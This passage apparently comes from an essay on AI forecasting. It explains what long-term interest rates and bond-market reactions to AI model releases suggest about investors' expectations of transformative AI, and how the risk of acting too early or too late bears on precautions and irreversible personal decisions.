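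### What interest rates reveal

If investors expect transformative AI soon, their saving and borrowing should affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It rests on a standard equation from economics:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of people's consumption, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, or if they see a high risk of extinction soon. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

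When Chow and his colleagues wrote their post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. If markets are wrong, someone who expects transformative AI can bet on higher rates and profit as soon as other investors change their minds, without waiting for AGI. If rates rose by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its price.

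The equation assumes that people know what growth will be, and the argument is much weaker when they are unsure. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% after ten years and stay there, and an 80% chance that it will remain at 2%. The 30-year interest rate would be 3% if they were sure growth would stay at 2%, and about 22% if they were sure of the jump. The probability-weighted average of these two rates is nearly 7%, but the market rate would be only about 3.7%.

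The reason is that a dollar in 30 years is worth almost nothing to people who will be hundreds of times richer. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the ordinary future, so a 20% chance of explosive growth cuts its price by about 20%. Spread over 30 years, that adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate. Even at a 50% chance, the rate would be about 5.3%. Inflation, government borrowing and other news can easily hide a change of 0.7 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't sure of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance.

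Economists also dispute the link between growth and saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but a new treatment that added decades of healthy life might give people a strong reason to save for it. Uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more.

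Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors react to AI news by looking at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their AGI date earlier. Rates showed no statistically significant change around the other 13.

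The simple argument predicts the opposite, that good news about AI should raise interest rates. Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. If the falls in expected growth had added up, 30 releases would have removed about 1.5 percentage points, most of a normal 2% growth rate. Investors seem unlikely to have become so pessimistic while putting so much money into AI.

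Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Or the gains may go to shareholders, so that bond buyers expect to be poorer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that interest rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors could care about who receives the gains as well as how large they are, but the result could also reflect other differences between the releases.

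The study is good evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but its statistical support is limited. Across all 30 releases, the fall in interest rates was significant by one of the two main tests when Andrews and Farboodi looked 15 trading days before and after each release. It wasn't significant over 30 days once they corrected for testing many maturities. The study also can't show when investors expect transformative AI, because the same fall could reflect opposite beliefs about growth.

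### Too early, too late or irreversible

Waiting for better evidence works only if the evidence comes in time. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive early. Full precautions would cost 30 units and prevent a loss of 100 if AGI does arrive early. Their expected benefit is only 20, so they aren't worth taking yet. But for 5 units the government could train inspectors and draft the rules, then complete the precautions for another 25 if it sees a clear warning. If a warning always comes in time before an early arrival, and never comes otherwise, this plan costs 10 on average and prevents an expected loss of 20. If the chance of a timely warning before an early arrival is less than one in three, even the first 5 units aren't worth spending.

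A funder that spends everything by 2028 will have nothing left for better projects in 2035, and a government that regulates too early may write rules for the wrong kind of system. But acting too late can do far more harm than acting too early if AI turns out to be very dangerous, because security measures and laws take years to put in place.

People need stronger evidence for decisions they can't undo than for ones they can. Someone who stops paying into a pension for three years can start again, though they will have lost those contributions and the returns on them. Someone who puts off having children for ten years because of an AGI forecast may find that it is too late. A laboratory that keeps a model private for six months can still release it afterwards, but it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.
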